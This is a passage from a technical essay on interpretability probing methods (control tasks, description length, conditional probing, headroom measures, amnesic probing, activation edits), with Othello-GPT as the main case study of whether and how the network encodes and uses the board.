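| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe gained a tenth of a point on the real task and could memorise nearly the whole control task. Dropout, the most popular way to restrain such probes, randomly switches off units during training, but it didn't reliably help. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units helped a lot.

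The linear probe's selectivity was 20.6 on the untrained layer, 26.0 on ELMo's first layer and 31.4 on its second. Probes on the second layer were almost as accurate as probes on the first, with much less help from word identity, so they must have relied more on something the network had learned.

The nonlinear probe often mislabelled "Systems" in the company name "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun instead of a singular one. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe detected signs of plurality and signs of a proper name separately and combined them itself.

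Nonlinear probes can still be useful. Hewitt and Liang tested probes on a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically. After they tuned every probe for selectivity, nonlinear probes were still the most accurate, at 92.8% against 91.0% for the simpler probe. They conclude that some syntactic information in ELMo is not available to the simpler probe.

Low selectivity is also hard to interpret. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), it leaves open whether the probe used spurious features or the relevant structure. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on a control task must come from the probe alone, arguing that a representation may contain information useful for predicting even random labels. Its method replaces the separate classifier with a prompt to the language model. This method scored 74.48% on a control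 task, about 20 points below its score on the real task. That made it look like the least selective method, although another experiment in the paper had suggested the opposite.

This objection would be serious for Othello. The closest counterpart to Hewitt and Liang's control would assign a random board to each of the 60 possible latest moves. With so few moves, even a linear probe could learn all 60 boards if the 512 activations still identify the latest move clearly. Its selectivity would then be close to zero, however well the network encoded the real board. Assigning random boards to sequences of three moves instead would make memorising much harder.

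Another kind of control tests for a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which hidden states from a language model's step-by-step reasoning will recover the answer when patched into another run. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising a state's position in the chain. One control therefore gives all states at the same position a single random label, and another shuffles the real labels among those states. The real probes beat the shuffled control in all 50 cases at the layers the paper focuses on. An equally simple control for Othello would shuffle boards among game positions with the same move number, to measure how much of a board probe's score comes from the move number.

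### Description length and conditional probing

Voita and Titov took another approach to probe capacity in 2020, in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*. They asked how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. If a probe gives the correct label probability $p$, sending that label takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a label takes few bits when the probe confidently predicts it and many when the probe confidently predicts a different one.

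In the online version, the sender divides the data into blocks and sends the labels of the first block with no probe at all. With $K$ possible labels this costs $\log_2 K$ bits each, or about 1.58 bits for the three labels of an Othello square. Sender and receiver then train identical probes on that block and use them to encode the next one, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. The total is

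$$L = n_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_i(\text{labels of block } i+1 \mid \text{activations}),$$

where $n_1$ is the number of labels in the first block, $S$ is the number of blocks, and $p_i$ is the probe trained on the first $i$ blocks. Two probes may end up equally accurate, but one that needs far more examples to get there makes more mistakes along the way and produces a longer code. Another version charges for the probe's weights directly.

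Conditional probing, which Hewitt, Liang and two colleagues proposed in 2021, deals with targets that are predictable from the input. As Garg summarises it, one trains a probe on a baseline $B$, such as the plain word embeddings, and another on $B$ joined to the activations $H$ of a deeper layer. The quantity of interest is the improvement,

$$I(H \to Y \mid B) = \mathcal{H}(Y \mid B) - \mathcal{H}(Y \mid B, H),$$

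where $Y$ is the target and $\mathcal{H}$ is the lowest prediction loss that the chosen kind of probe can reach. Testing $H$ and $B$ separately would penalise the deeper layer for any word identity it had discarded, even if it had added something new. Under conditional probing, deeper layers turned out to contain more additional information than separate comparisons had suggested.

### Floor, ceiling and headroom

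Garg, in a preprint of October 2026, adds an upper reference point. The floor is the best score available from a restricted set of inputs $O$, which the researcher has to declare. The ceiling is the best score available from the full input, and the headroom is the gap between them. For a continuous target $T$, the floor is

$$\rho_O^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{Var}(T \mid O)]}{\text{Var}(T)},$$

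the share of the target's variance that $O$ can account for. The ceiling has the same formula with the full input in place of $O$. Garg then reports what fraction of the headroom a probe recovers:

$$U = \frac{\text{score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}.$$

The ceiling matters when the input doesn't fully determine the target. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several simulated studies into one estimate. To weight the studies properly, a network had to infer how much their true effects differed. When Garg switched to noisier studies, the $R^2$ of a probe for the total weight fell from 0.64 to 0.40 because the new data contained less information about the target. The ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47, while the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The probe recovered 0.78 of the gap between floor and ceiling before the change and 0.82 after it, so the lower $R^2$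 was not evidence of a worse representation.

In Othello the moves determine the board, so the ceiling is exactly 1 and the formula simplifies to

$$U = \frac{\text{score} - \text{floor}}{1 - \text{floor}} = 1 - \frac{1 - \text{score}}{1 - \text{floor}}.$$

When the score is accuracy, this is the share of the floor's errors that the probe eliminates. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) had used a measure of the same form, called "probe error reduction", with the error on shuffled labels instead of the floor's error.

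Garg built three baselines for Othello-GPT probes, each using more information about the square than the last. The most informative one uses who placed the disc on a square and how long ago, but never simulates a flip. Early in the game, a probe can barely beat it. After black's opening C5, for example, a board without flips is wrong only about D5. The possible improvement grows as flips accumulate, but it stays at zero in the corners, because no line of discs can enclose a corner and the disc there keeps its original colour. Correct answers in the corners are therefore no evidence that the network keeps track of flips.

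The two sets of floors should not be mixed. One comes from a linear decoder, and the other from the best of several decoders, including the linear one, a small neural network and boosted decision trees.

| What the decoder knows about a square | Absolute, linear | Absolute, bank | Relative, linear | Relative, bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location and move number | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Also any of the last four moves played there, and distance to the latest move | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
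| Also who placed a disc there, and when | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

In the bottom row, the bank beats the linear decoder by four points for absolute labels but only one for relative labels. Garg records the player who placed a disc relative to the player to move. To turn this into black or white, a decoder has to multiply it by whose turn it is. A linear decoder can't do that, which probably explains much of the four-point gap.

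For the relative encoding, Garg's linear probe scored 0.986. Against the linear floor of 0.803,

$$U = \frac{0.986 - 0.803}{1 - 0.803} = \frac{0.183}{0.197} \approx 0.93.$$

The linear probe for absolute colours scored 0.745, below its linear floor of 0.762:

$$U = \frac{0.745 - 0.762}{1 - 0.762} = \frac{-0.017}{0.238} \approx -0.07.$$

With the bank's floors, the two results are 0.92 and −0.30. Conditional probing leads to the same conclusion. Adding the network's activations to the placement features raised linear accuracy from 0.808 to 0.989 on relative labels but did not raise it on absolute labels (0.768 without, 0.767 with). The absolute linear score is therefore not evidence that the network tracks flips, although the relative probe recovers the effect of flips from the same network.

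### How far to trust the headroom figures

Garg also reports that a nonlinear probe for absolute colours recovers only 45% of the headroom above the bank's floor. The figure is probably low because the probe was weak. Garg had 1,000 games and fitted the probe for each square on about 4,700 positions, and it scored 89.2%. Li and colleagues got 98.3% with the same kind of probe. With a floor of 80%, their probe would recover about 91% of the headroom, twice as much. This comparison is rough because the test positions differ.

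Unlike Garg, Li and colleagues did not split their training and test data by whole game, which might have inflated their score. But Nanda and colleagues report 98.7% on held-out games, so Garg's small training set is the likelier cause of the gap, and Garg calls the probe accuracies lower bounds. The same small set was enough for a linear probe to reach 0.986 on relative labels. With plenty of data, the two kinds of probe score within a percentage point of each other, so they differ mainly in how many examples they need, which description length measures.

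The negative result for the linear absolute probe also depends on which study's probe is used. Nanda and colleagues' best score, 75.0%, is below both floors, as is Garg's. Li and colleagues' best score, 79.6%, is above the linear floor and about level with the bank's. Even that score is not evidence that a linear probe for black and white detects the effect of flips, since placement alone can produce the same score.

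The result for relative labels is much more robust, although it also depends on the choice of floor. Garg's decoders use information only about the square being predicted. They can capture the fact that old discs near the centre have often been flipped, but they can't detect that a particular disc now has opposing discs on both sides. Garg acknowledges that a floor with a rough rule for flips would be higher, which would leave less room for improvement. If such a rule got 95% of squares right, Nanda and colleagues' probe, at 99.6%, would still eliminate 92% of the remaining errors.

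## Does the network use the board it encodes?

Linear probes recover the board from Othello-GPT far more accurately than simple features of the move list would allow, so the network must have computed most of what the probes find. This doesn't show that the encoded board influences the predicted moves, because neural networks can encode information their task doesn't require, as experiments on language have shown.

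### Information that goes unused

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained several small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained some only on examples in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the judgement, and others on the same amount of ordinary data. Probes for tense did equally well on both. For one network design, the probe scored 82.8% after past-tense training and 82.9% after ordinary training, where guessing would give 50%. Results were similar for probes that tested whether subjects and objects were singular or plural, with differences of less than three points.

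Much of this information came from pretrained word vectors. When the same design started with random word vectors, its tense scores dropped to about 63%, but they still hardly depended on whether tense was useful. Ravichander and colleagues then built an artificial task in which a network decided whether two strings of a's and b's began with the same letter. They inserted a c, which had no bearing on the answer, into a random half of the strings. Probes still detected the c well above chance, though less well in smaller networks.

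One way to test whether information matters is to delete it. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this with BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. They trained a linear probe for a property, removed the directions it used from the activations, and repeated this with new probes until no linear probe did appreciably better than always guessing the most common label. Then they measured how well BERT still predicted words. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions. The table gives some of their results in per cent.

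| Property | Probe accuracy | Always the most common label | Word prediction before | After deleting the property | After deleting random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained part of speech | 89.5 | 13.2 | 94.1 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5 | 86.1 | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

A probe can identify the starts of phrases quite well, but deleting that information did not harm the predictions. Deleting part-of-speech information ruined them, but this meant removing 585 directions, and removing 585 random directions was enough to cause much of the damage. Across six properties, a small sample, probe accuracy was almost uncorrelated with the damage from deletion.

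Even the result for phrases needs some care, because BERT's input included the word it was supposed to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid that word, deleting information about phrase starts lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, while deleting random directions lowered it to 57.5%. Deletion lowered accuracy more in some middle layers, so BERT may use the information before the last layer. The method also removes only what a linear probe can find, and probes on later layers sometimes recovered part of the deleted property.

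Using the board would help Othello-GPT more than using tense would have helped those networks, because the board determines which moves are legal. But Othello-GPT could also predict moves by applying rules of thumb to the move list, and encode the board only as a by-product. To test this, researchers changed the encoded board and checked whether the predicted moves changed with it.

### Changing one square

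Li and colleagues used their nonlinear probes in reverse. They kept the probe's weights fixed and adjusted the activations until the probe reported a different board:

1. Give the network a partial game and run it up to a chosen layer.
2. Pick one square and a new label for it. Call the edited board $B'$.
3. Change the activation vector $x$ at the latest move in small steps,
$$x' \leftarrow x - \alpha \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p(x), B')}{\partial x},$$
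where $p(x)$ is the probe's answer, $\mathcal{L}$ is the cross-entropy loss and $\alpha$ is the step size.
4. Run the next layer on the edited vector, edit its output in the same way, and repeat up to the last layer.
5. Count the legal moves on $B'$, take that many of the network's top-ranked moves, and compare the two lists.

The score is the number of illegal moves in the network's list plus the number of legal moves missing from it. In the earlier example, changing D5 from black to white after the opening C5 leaves white with the legal moves B5, C4, D3, E6 and F5. Without an edit, the network's top five would be C4, C6 and E6 plus two moves with almost no probability. If those two are also illegal on the edited board, the list contains three illegal moves and is missing three legal ones, so the score is six.

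Li and colleagues ran 1,000 tests on boards that legal play can reach and 1,000 on boards that it can't. Editing from the fourth layer onwards worked best. The average number of errors fell from 2.68 to 0.12 on reachable boards and from 2.59 to 0.06 on unreachable ones. The lists of predicted and legal moves have the same length, so each wrong move also leaves out a legal one, which makes two errors. The predictions were therefore flawless in at least 94% of the tests on reachable boards and at least 97% of those on unreachable ones.

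Unreachable boards are the stricter test. On a reachable board, an edit might happen to produce activations much like those from a real game, and the network could respond with the moves it had learned to associate with them. No game leads to an unreachable board, so the network can't have learned that board's legal moves as a set. It may still have learned the patterns that make individual moves legal. In the example, F5 becomes legal because the black disc on E5 now has a white disc behind it, and lines like that are common in ordinary games. So the test rules out memory of whole positions, but not a collection of rules about single lines. A network with such rules would still be using the board, since each rule depends on a few of the encoded squares.

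The same edits can show which squares a prediction depends on. Li and colleagues edited each square in turn and recorded how far the probability of a given move fell. They called the picture this produced a latent saliency map. In the network trained on random games, the squares that made the move legal stood out clearly. Many other squares also mattered in the network trained on championship games, as one would expect if that network was predicting good moves.

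These maps miss some relevant discs. If a move encloses two discs in a row, recolouring the farther one still leaves the nearer one enclosed, so the move stays legal and only the nearer disc appears on the map. If a move flips discs along two lines, it stays legal when either line is broken, so the map may show neither line.

### Adding one direction

Gradient descent can change 512 activations in any way that satisfies the probe, and a nonlinear probe leaves a lot of room for strange solutions. Nanda and colleagues replaced the whole procedure with one addition per layer:

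$$x' = x + \alpha\, w_d,$$

where $w_d$ is the linear probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" on the chosen square, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the push. They also tested erasing a disc, which Li and colleagues had not done. These are the average errors over 1,000 tests:

| Edit | No intervention | Gradient descent | Adding one direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
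| Erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

The simple edit works at least as well and leaves much less room for other explanations, because the probe sets its direction and only its size has to be chosen. Nanda and colleagues had similar success in the second half of the game, and found a weaker but clear effect when they edited the network's record of which discs had just flipped.

The gradient edits used black and white labels, and the additions used "mine" and "yours". Both can work on the same network because the player to move is fixed within a single position, so changing a disc's colour also changes its owner.

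### Why one layer is often not enough

Nanda and colleagues found that the predictions changed only when they edited enough layers. In one example, Li and colleagues flipped the disc on C4 in the fifth layer, but the probe on the sixth layer showed the original colour again. When they repeated the edit in later layers, the original colour stopped coming back.

One explanation is that the edit changes only the vector at the latest move. The vectors at earlier moves still hold information from the real game, and attention heads in later layers keep adding it to the edited vector. Li and colleagues give this as their reason for editing every later layer. Nanda and colleagues similarly suggest that information from earlier layers stays in the residual stream and the network keeps using it.

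They also raise the possibility of self-repair, or the Hydra effect, named in a 2023 study of language models. When researchers in that study disabled one component, later components changed their behaviour and made up for part of the loss. If Othello-GPT does this, its later layers would respond to the edit itself, whereas under the first explanation they would write the same thing about C4 with or without the edit. Both explanations predict a restored C4, but comparing what the sixth layer adds in the two runs would help to tell them apart.

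The choice of starting layer also matters. Li and colleagues suggest that very early layers don't yet encode the board reliably enough to edit. When they started editing only in the deepest layers, the probe decoded the edited board, but the predicted moves didn't change to match it, presumably because too little computation remained. If the board directions acted directly on the output scores, late edits should work as well as earlier ones, so the directions probably affect the output through layers that compute legal moves from the board.

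### Replacing the whole board

Baldwin's 2024 University of Chicago project, *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, took such edits much further. Baldwin trained a network of the same design on 5 million random games. The trained network predicted legal moves in 99.8% of positions. The linear probes used "mine" and "yours" labels that stayed correct after a player passed.

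Editing a single layer was sometimes enough to change the predicted moves. In one example, Baldwin flipped two discs in layer four, and the network gave the newly legal moves equal probability and dropped the illegal ones. Another edit, meant to recolour only A1, also recoloured its diagonal neighbour B2 because the probe's directions for the two squares overlap. Recolouring A1 alone would have left the legal moves unchanged, but with B2 recoloured too, the legal move B4 lost most of its probability. The network itself may encode the two squares with overlapping directions, or the probe may have learned that one square is a weak clue to the other. Either way, the predicted moves matched the board that the edit produced.

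Baldwin then replaced the entire encoded board at once. A linear probe multiplies the activations by a matrix to produce 192 scores. The matrix's pseudo-inverse converts a desired set of scores into an activation vector that produces them as nearly as possible. Baldwin computed such a vector for a position from a different game and overwrote the residual stream with it. This discards any information in the original vector that the probe doesn't use. If the network's legal-move predictions depended mainly on that information at that point, they should have become much less accurate.

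Baldwin replaced the network's internal vector with one for a different board. Over roughly 28,000 tests, the network gave the least probability to illegal moves when the replacement was made in layers four and five. In the example that Baldwin shows, the probabilities were uneven, but the network still clearly separated moves that were legal on the new board from those that weren't. When Baldwin replaced the vector in earlier layers, the board largely reverted to that of the real game. In later layers, the new vector lacked intermediate results that the network would normally have by then. Probes read the board most accurately in layer six, after the layers where replacement worked best.

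### Changing whose turn it is

Baldwin's probes identified the player to move with more than 99% accuracy, but this is weak evidence by itself because counting moves nearly gives the answer. Editing the encoded player to move was more informative. Adding the "black to play" direction in layer one on white's turn did not change the encoded board immediately. Over the next few layers, the network built a board with the owners of most pieces swapped, and its predictions became roughly the moves that black could make. In one example, nearly all the predictions were correct, but two illegal moves had the same probability as the legal ones, and the probes showed mistakes in the swapped board.

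The edit still gave fairly coherent results as late as layer three, though it had to be stronger at later layers. It usually failed in the first several moves of a game. Overall, these results are good evidence that the network uses whose turn it is to work out who owns each disc, as the "mine" and "yours" encoding would require.

### A feature that resisted editing

In a further experiment, Baldwin gave each simulated player a favourite corner. A player chose the legal move closest to that corner 80% of the time and a random legal move otherwise. A new network trained on 5 million such games learned this pattern. After a few moves that favoured the top left, it predicted more moves towards that corner.

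Probes for the player's favourite corner reached 99% accuracy. To see how much of this the board alone could explain, Baldwin trained the same kind of probe on the original network, which was not trained on biased games. That probe scored 93%, since discs piled up in one corner are a strong clue to the player's preference. The gap suggests that the network trained on biased games encodes the preference itself, but the board could explain most of the probe's accuracy.

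Editing the preference worked poorly. By repeating the edit over several layers, Baldwin could make a move towards the new corner the most likely, but the originally preferred move was still more likely than the other legal moves. No setting turned a top-left preference into a bottom-right one, and stronger edits made all moves about equally likely, legal or not. The probes showed that this happened because the edit immediately scrambled the encoded board, which later layers then restored.

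A probe trained only for accuracy will use any feature that helps predict its target, including discs near the corner, so pushing activations along its direction partly amounts to adding and removing discs. The network's predictions plainly follow the preference, so the failed edit doesn't show that the network doesn't use it. A failed edit may just mean that the probe's direction mixes the target with something else.

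### Edits that work through a dormant pathway

A successful edit can mislead as well. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, constructed a tiny network in which an edit gives exactly the right output by a route that the network never normally uses. It has one input $x$, three hidden units and one output $y$:

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3.$$

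The network copies its input to its output through unit $h_3$. Unit $h_1$ also varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. Unit $h_2$ could affect the output but is always zero, so it is dormant.

Suppose an experimenter runs the network on 5, then on 1, and in the second run replaces only the component along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ with its value from the first. The hidden units change from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output is $2 \cdot 2 + 1 = 5$. The edit produced this output by using the variation in $h_1$ to switch on $h_2$, while $h_3$ still held its value for 1, so the result wrongly suggests that this direction carries the input.

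Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 Small, a language model. In their task, Mary and John go to a store, John gives something to someone, and the model should complete the sentence with "Mary". They used optimisation to search for a single direction that carries the order of the names, then measured the percentage of the gap between the two names' scores that an edit along it removed. A value above 100% means that the wrong name scores higher on average.

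Replacing all the hidden activations of one MLP didn't shift the model toward the wrong name (−8%), but editing a single direction within them removed 46.7% of the gap. Most of that effect depended on a part of the direction that the MLP's output weights map to zero. Without this part, the edit removed 13.5%. Editing a direction in the residual stream removed 140.7% of the gap, or 127.5% when a similar part of that direction was left out. Makelov and colleagues conclude that edits to the residual stream are less prone to this problem.

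Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, defend the search method, which several of them had helped to develop. They argue that activations naturally vary in directions the next layer ignores, so a good direction can have a component in them, and a test that removes this component will reject sound explanations. For example, they apply the test to $h_3$ in the tiny network. With the component removed, the edit gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would classify even $h_3$ as an illusion.

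That calculation leaves the trimmed direction shorter than before. Makelov and colleagues define their edits with directions of length one, and rescaling the trimmed direction to that length makes the edit give 5 again. But the same happens with the misleading direction, because the network has only one output and trimming leaves both directions pointing the same way. We therefore can't tell from this tiny network whether the test works, although the general point about ignored directions still holds.

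Wu and colleagues also doubt the evidence from GPT-2. The MLP edit changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components contribute to the signal, so one that closes half the gap is important even if it can't change the answer alone. The two groups largely agree about the residual stream, where Wu and colleagues repeated the search and changed the answer in about 70% of cases.

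The Othello edits are all in the residual stream, which makes a misleading result less likely. They also use directions from probes trained to read the board, without regard to how an edit would affect the predicted moves. In GPT-2, the misleading direction came from a search for edits that changed the output. For the Othello-GPT edits to mislead in the same way, probe directions for dozens of squares would have to activate dormant pathways by accident, and each pathway would have to produce the right legal moves.

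### Control and the normal route

Adding a vector can still produce activations that would not occur in any real game. Baldwin's strongest edits pushed activations so far that the network no longer distinguished legal from illegal moves. But such damage should produce noise, and it is hard to see how it would produce the exact set of legal moves for a board the network has never encountered. Adding random vectors of the same size would be a good control, like the random deletions in amnesic probing. The test can also fail, as it did when Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu edited the board in their one-layer network.

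Changing the encoded board doesn't show whether the network normally gets its legal moves from it. In an ordinary run, the encoded board agrees with everything else the network has worked out from the move list, so the network could have two routes to the legal moves that give the same answer. An edit repeated in every layer may overpower the route that doesn't use the encoded board. Baldwin's replacement of the whole vector is stronger evidence that the network uses the board, because it removes whatever else the vector contained. But the vectors at earlier moves remain, and the predictions got worse after the replacement.

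Removing the probe's directions from Othello-GPT's residual stream would test whether the network needs the encoded board to predict legal moves. If it could still predict them, it would have to have another way to compute them. The experiment would also need a control that removes the same number of random directions. Telling three labels apart on 64 squares can take up to 128 directions, a quarter of the residual stream, and removing that many could harm predictions whatever they encode.

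## How does Othello-GPT compute the board?

Editing Othello-GPT's encoded board changes the moves it predicts, but these edits bypass the components that produced the encoding. To find those components, researchers can split a linear probe's score for "C4 is mine" into contributions from each attention head and MLP neuron, and see which raise the score and which lower it.

### Which squares are occupied

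Because discs never leave the board, the move list shows directly which squares are occupied, and the network only has to bring the list together at the current position. Attention heads in the first layer do this. Leaving aside the vectors that mark each move's place in the sequence, head $h$ adds

$$\sum_{s \le t} a_{ts}\, P_h(m_s)$$

at position $t$, where $m_s$ is the move at position $s$, $a_{ts}$ is the attention weight on it, and $P_h(m)$ is the vector that the head writes for move $m$.

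Nanda and colleagues calculated $P_h(m)$ from the network's weights and compared it with the probe's "empty" direction for the same square. Across the 60 playable squares, the average cosine similarity was −0.862. Two unrelated directions in a space of 512 dimensions would typically have a similarity within about 0.05 of zero. So when A4 appears in the list, the head adds something close to the opposite of "A4 is empty" to every later position that attends to it. (Their formula takes the maximum over heads. For negative numbers that is the weakest match, so the best head may match even better.)

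Evidence from the activations is consistent with the evidence from the weights. A probe's accuracy at telling empty from occupied squares rises from 76.8% just before the first layer's attention heads to 98.9% just after them. Nanda and colleagues also replaced the move A4 in partial games with another move that kept the game legal. This changed the outputs of particular first-layer heads along the "A4 is empty" direction, and which heads changed depended on who had played A4.

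### Who placed each disc

In the first layer, two of the eight attention heads attend only to one side's moves and three attend only to the other's, where the sides are defined relative to the player to move. The two groups write their information separately, so later components can receive both the fact that A4 is occupied and which side placed the disc there.

*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* sorts the attention heads of its retrained network into four rough types, according to whether they attend to one player's moves, the other player's moves, the latest move or the first move. In a sample game, the player-specific heads in early layers attended to moves from the whole game, while those in later layers attended mainly to the most recent ones. The heads that attend to the first move may not be getting useful information from it, because a head's attention weights must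 add up to one even when no move is relevant.

Garg's linear decoder labelled 80% of squares correctly using only who placed each disc and when, without simulating flips. The linear probe of Nanda and colleagues reached 90.9% after what was probably the first full layer. The test positions differ, and Garg's decoder used information about only one square at a time, but the gap suggests that the network has begun to account for flips by that point.

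### Which discs have just flipped

To recognise a flip, the network must combine the contents of at least three squares in a line. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) traces a single example, in which white encloses a black disc between two white ones. The second layer's MLP already treats the enclosed disc as white. According to the analysis, particular attention heads in the first layer supply the colours of the discs, and the MLP uses them to recognise the white-black-white line.

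Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes to detect which discs the latest move had flipped. The F1 score rose from 74.8 at the earliest layer they tested to 91.6 two layers later, and peaked at 97.1. To test whether later computation depends on this information, they picked a disc that had just flipped, subtracted the probe's "flipped" direction for that square from the model's activations, and compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on a board where the disc had not flipped. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 1.686 to 0.486.

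The edit therefore removed about 71% of the errors, whereas changing a disc's encoded owner directly had removed about 96%. A disc that has just flipped always belongs to the player who has just moved, so the "flipped" direction for a square probably overlaps with the direction for its owner. Subtracting the "flipped" direction might work partly by changing the encoded owner, in which case the network might not use a separate record of flips. One could check this by removing the overlap before making the edit.

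### Why eight layers can't replay sixty moves

A person would normally keep one board and update it after every move. Each update needs the finished board from the move before:

$$\text{board}_t = \text{update}(\text{board}_{t-1},\, \text{move}_t).$$

In the opening C5, C4, B3, B4, D3, C6, A4, where black moves first, white places a disc on C4. The disc turns black when black plays B3, white when white plays B4, and black again when black plays A4. This last move encloses B4 and C4 only because black flipped D4 with D3 two moves earlier. Working out the color of C4 by replaying the game therefore requires tracking these earlier flips correctly.

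If each update takes one layer, a transformer can update the board move by move for only as many moves as it has layers. The board after move 1 is ready after layer 1. Position 2 can read it in layer 2, position 3 can read the result in layer 3, and so on, so Othello-GPT's eight layers get only as far as the board after move 8. Nanda and colleagues point out that a full game would need 60 layers. Adding more positions doesn't help, because a head in layer 5 can read only what earlier positions had computed by the end of layer 4.

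Yet probes recover nearly the whole board by the fifth or sixth layer, even after dozens of moves. The network must therefore work on all the positions in parallel, using partly finished information from earlier ones. (The 60-layer figure applies to replaying the game one move at a time. Other procedures may need far fewer layers.)

### Many local rules

Lin and colleagues proposed in 2024 that Othello-GPT computes the board with a large collection of local rules. Each rule uses information from a few squares and shifts the network's encoding of who owns some of them. A rule can be wrong in a particular position, as long as the other rules usually outweigh it.

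*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* builds on their work and describes one of the neurons they found, L1N421, in the second layer's MLP. If a player just placed a disc on A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs", meaning belonging to the player who just moved.

We can test this rule on the seven-move opening above and on a nine-move opening that also ends with A4: C5, C4, B3, B4, C3, C6, F4, D3, A4. In both games black plays A4, so "theirs" means black.

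| Square | Seven moves: before A4 | Seven moves: after A4 | Nine moves: before A4 | Nine moves: after A4 | Neuron's push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B4 | white | black | white | black | black |
| C4 | white | black | black | black | black |
| D4 | black | black | white | white | black |

In the seven-move game, all three of the neuron's pushes are correct. In the nine-move game, A4 encloses only B4, because C4 is already black. D4 stays white, so the neuron pushes it the wrong way.

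The rule checks only whether B4 and C4 are occupied. Checking who owns them would be more reliable, but ownership is still uncertain this early in the network, while occupancy is almost completely settled after the first layer's attention heads. That may be why the neuron uses such a rough condition.

For the network to encode D4 correctly in the nine-move game, other components have to outweigh this neuron. If $a_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$, $v_j$ is the vector it adds to the residual stream when active, and $w_{\text{theirs}}$ and $w_{\text{mine}}$ are the probe's directions for D4, then the MLP neurons together change the balance between the two labels by

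$$\sum_j a_j\; v_j \cdot (w_{\text{theirs}} - w_{\text{mine}}).$$

Attention heads contribute to the same balance. D4's encoded owner depends on the total, so a single mistaken neuron does little harm.

Lin and colleagues also ablated (switched off) neurons that respond to patterns that make a particular move legal. In the middle and later layers, except the last, ablating such a neuron lowered the probability of its move by 1.5% on average and hardly affected the other moves. We'd expect a small effect when many neurons contribute to the same computation. But these ablations test how the network gets from the board to legal moves, so they only indirectly support the claim that the network computes the board with local rules.

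*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* gives more direct but mixed evidence on the earlier layers. The researchers fitted a small decision tree to each neuron to predict its activation from up to four yes-or-no questions about the board, the latest move and the latest flips. Accuracy on legal moves stayed high when they replaced the neurons that the trees described well with the trees themselves, but dropped sharply when they deleted those neurons. However, most of these neurons were in the sixth and seventh layers, after the model has computed most of the board. The first five layers seemed to build the board in a more distributed way.

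This result weakens the case for local rules, but perhaps only slightly. The trees could use the true current board, but not who had originally placed each disc or how long ago, so a neuron in an early layer that follows a simple rule about that history may still look complicated to them. However, the paper cites work by Maar (2025) on "flip" circuits, which carry changes of ownership from one move to later ones across the whole board. It describes these circuits as explicitly not rule-based, so local rules are probably only part of the process.

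### Does a sum of local rules track the board?

A collection of rough rules arguably does not count as a board-tracking mechanism. A program that tracks an Othello board has one procedure for flipping discs and applies it to every square and direction. L1N421 works for only one move and one line, does not account for who owns the discs, and produces errors that other components have to correct.

The lack of a single visible procedure is weak evidence, though, because the architecture nearly rules one out. An ordinary program loops over the squares and directions, but a transformer's MLP has no loop and no built-in way to reuse a check made for column 4 on column 5. Even a network that applied the flipping rule perfectly might need separate neurons for separate lines. An 8×8 board has 960 combinations of a playable square, a direction and a number of enclosed discs. Othello-GPT has 2,048 neurons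 in each MLP, enough for each combination to have one or more neurons of its own.

The roughness of the rules is a better reason for doubt. An exact procedure works in any position, but rules that are only usually right depend on their mistakes cancelling out, and training ensures this only for the kinds of positions that occur in training games. The edits to unreachable boards don't resolve this doubt, because they insert the board directly and test only how the network uses it. The network that Li and colleagues trained without games that opened with C5 doesn't resolve it either, because local rules could carry over to a new opening.

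I'd draw the line at what a "mechanism for tracking the board" has to do.

If computing the board only means working out each square's owner from the moves and passing the result on, a sum of local rules qualifies, and Othello-GPT's makes very few errors. If it requires a form of the flipping rule that works in every position, nobody has found one in the model. Local rules should produce errors mostly in positions where several usually reliable cues mislead at once, such as those with unusually long lines or discs that have flipped many times, while an exact procedure would have no such weak spots.

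### Do methods without labels find the same parts?

Probes look for the labels that researchers give them, so they can't tell us whether single squares are the network's own units. A sparse autoencoder doesn't use labels. It approximates each activation vector $x$ as

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i,$$

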